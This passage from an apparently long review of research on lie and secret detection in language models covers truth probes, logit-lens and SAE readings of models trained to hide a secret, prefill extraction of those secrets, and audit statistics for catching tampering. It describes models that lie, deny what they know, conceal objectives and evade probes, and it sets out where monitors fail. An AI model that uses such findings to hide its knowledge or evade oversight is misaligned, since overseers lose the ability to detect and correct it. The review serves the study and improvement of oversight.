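The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Probes of the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those of later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Jayabahu found a similar pattern: probes trained on allies were perfect at earlier layers of the deceptive models but made errors at later ones. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on familiar cases as it does at the best layer. An overseer can apply this rule without labelled lies, but two artificial set-ups are limited evidence that it works in general.

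Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging unusual cases without deciding what was true. They recorded how the probes' outputs varied across layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.94. An overseer can use such a flag to decide when to distrust an answer, but not to find the right one.

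The experiments also cast doubt on an earlier hope that probes could do without labels. *Contrast-consistent search*, proposed in 2022, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. If it worked, human mistakes in the labels would not matter. In the tests with Alice and Bob, it recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though being able to train on all of them was supposed to be its advantage. One attractive property was that it rarely ended up following the model's output.

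### Models trained to keep a secret

Finding an unknown fact is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the training data, so each model had to infer it from examples of hints.

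Cywiński and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's last step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which words score highest. Over ten responses from each model, the lens's top guess was right at least once for 35% of the models, and one of its top five guesses was right at least once for 75%. SAE latents did equally well with one guess and reached 55% with five. But another language model guessed the word from the hints alone at least once for 95% of the models. Cywiński and colleagues doubt this would work with a model that was actively concealing an objective, because such a model would give no hints.

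*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by the same group and others, added two more kinds of secret. One set of models gave advice based on the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. Another followed coded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. Internal readings generally helped the auditor, but readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret, generally did not. This control shows that the useful signal came from the secret and not from the text.

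Even so, the most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. When the researchers began the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and coded-instruction secrets. Internal readings did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so many activations recorded during refusals don't contain it. An overseer who finds no sign of a fact during a denial has therefore learned little, and would do better to take readings during a task that depends on the fact.

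The way researchers create such models can also make internal readings look unrealistically good. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on little besides the secret, which left traces of it throughout their activations. Mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data reduced the problem.

Such a test also requires that the model know the fact. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) cites evidence that many models trained to lie don't hold the belief they deny. The researchers who found this built new models whose beliefs they had verified. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models, while a judge that read the model's written chain of thought still did well. Overseers may not be able to rely on such a judge, because OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning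 had become harder to monitor.

### Truth probes on new kinds of lie

Whether a probe works on new data depends on how that data differs from its training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to question answering. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores when a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, was tested on lies about science or history. But all the lies came from the same role-play prompt, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Testing a probe on a new subject is a weak test if the same cue still distinguishes lies from honest answers.

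*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of truth as well as the subject. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the others. They almost completely failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

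A probe trained on all these kinds of lie together did well on every one. A single direction can therefore separate truth from falsehood in all of them, although training the separate probes did not find it. Because the joint probe was trained on examples of each kind, its success is not evidence that it would detect a kind missing from its training data.

The model may also not use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. This is acceptable for an overseer, since a state can be a good record without driving behaviour, but then interventions could not confirm what the direction means.

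Training that has nothing to do with a probe can also weaken it. Probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-3.3-70B's base model, but only 0.62 after chat training.

An even harder test is a lie that uses the same words as an honest answer. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, includes hazardous questions that a model can answer but claims it can't. On these, one standard probe of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12, far worse than chance. Al Zami and colleagues point out that flagging every reply that denies knowledge would score 0.916 on this set without reading any activations.

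Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that consisted of the exact words "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Directions derived from having a model play deceptive and honest characters mostly could no longer separate the two, which suggests that they had been tracking the wording. The researchers then built another direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, writing the same denial after each. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, so the result may partly reflect those differences rather than what the model knew.

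A detector with a good AUROC can also be a poor alarm, because AUROC measures how well the detector ranks answers and doesn't set a threshold for flagging them. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If 10 of 10,000 answers are lies, a detector with those rates would flag about 100 honest answers and catch, on average, fewer than five lies.

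Other recent tests support a cautious view. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes of Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile when the data changed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who state falsehoods, and found that the probes differed most in their training data. Some probes that their developers had presented as deception detectors had, in effect, learned to detect lies.

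*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive responses and argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception. This suits an overseer who knows which kinds to expect. Like joint training, though, it doesn't cover kinds of deception that nobody thought to train for.

### What a clean audit can establish

An overseer can put a number on a reading's reliability by checking it against known facts. Suppose they draw 300 cases at random, find out what happened in each, and discover no misreadings. If the true rate of misreadings were $p$, and the cases were independent, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

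$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

An overseer who checks 300 cases and finds no misreadings can be 95% confident that the misreading rate is below about 1%. When there are no misreadings, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single misreading among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This figure covers all misreadings together, and tampering is rare. If only six of the 300 cases involved tampering, the audit caught six out of six, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of

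$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%$$

on the share of tampering that the reading misses. To bring this limit down to 1%, the overseer needs about 300 cases of tampering, and will probably have to stage most of them.

The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose 5% of the cases in actual use are of a kind the sample could not include, such as attacks on the camera's software. If the reading fails on all of these and on up to 1% of the rest, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Checking more cases like those in the sample could not bring this worst case below 5%.

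An ordinary audit cannot include cases where nobody can find out what happened, and some of these are the cases for which an overseer most wants to use internal states. Staging some of them helps, but thousands of staged scenes may represent only a few kinds of attack, and the overseer needs to know whether reading internal states works on a new kind.

Overseers could estimate the share of new kinds of attack a probe would miss by leaving one kind out of its training, testing the probe on that kind, and repeating the process for each kind. If the method succeeded on all ten kinds tested, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss would be about 26%, however many scenes of each kind the overseers had staged. This figure assumes that the ten kinds are a random sample of those that thieves will use, but a thief who knows about the probe has a reason to choose something else.
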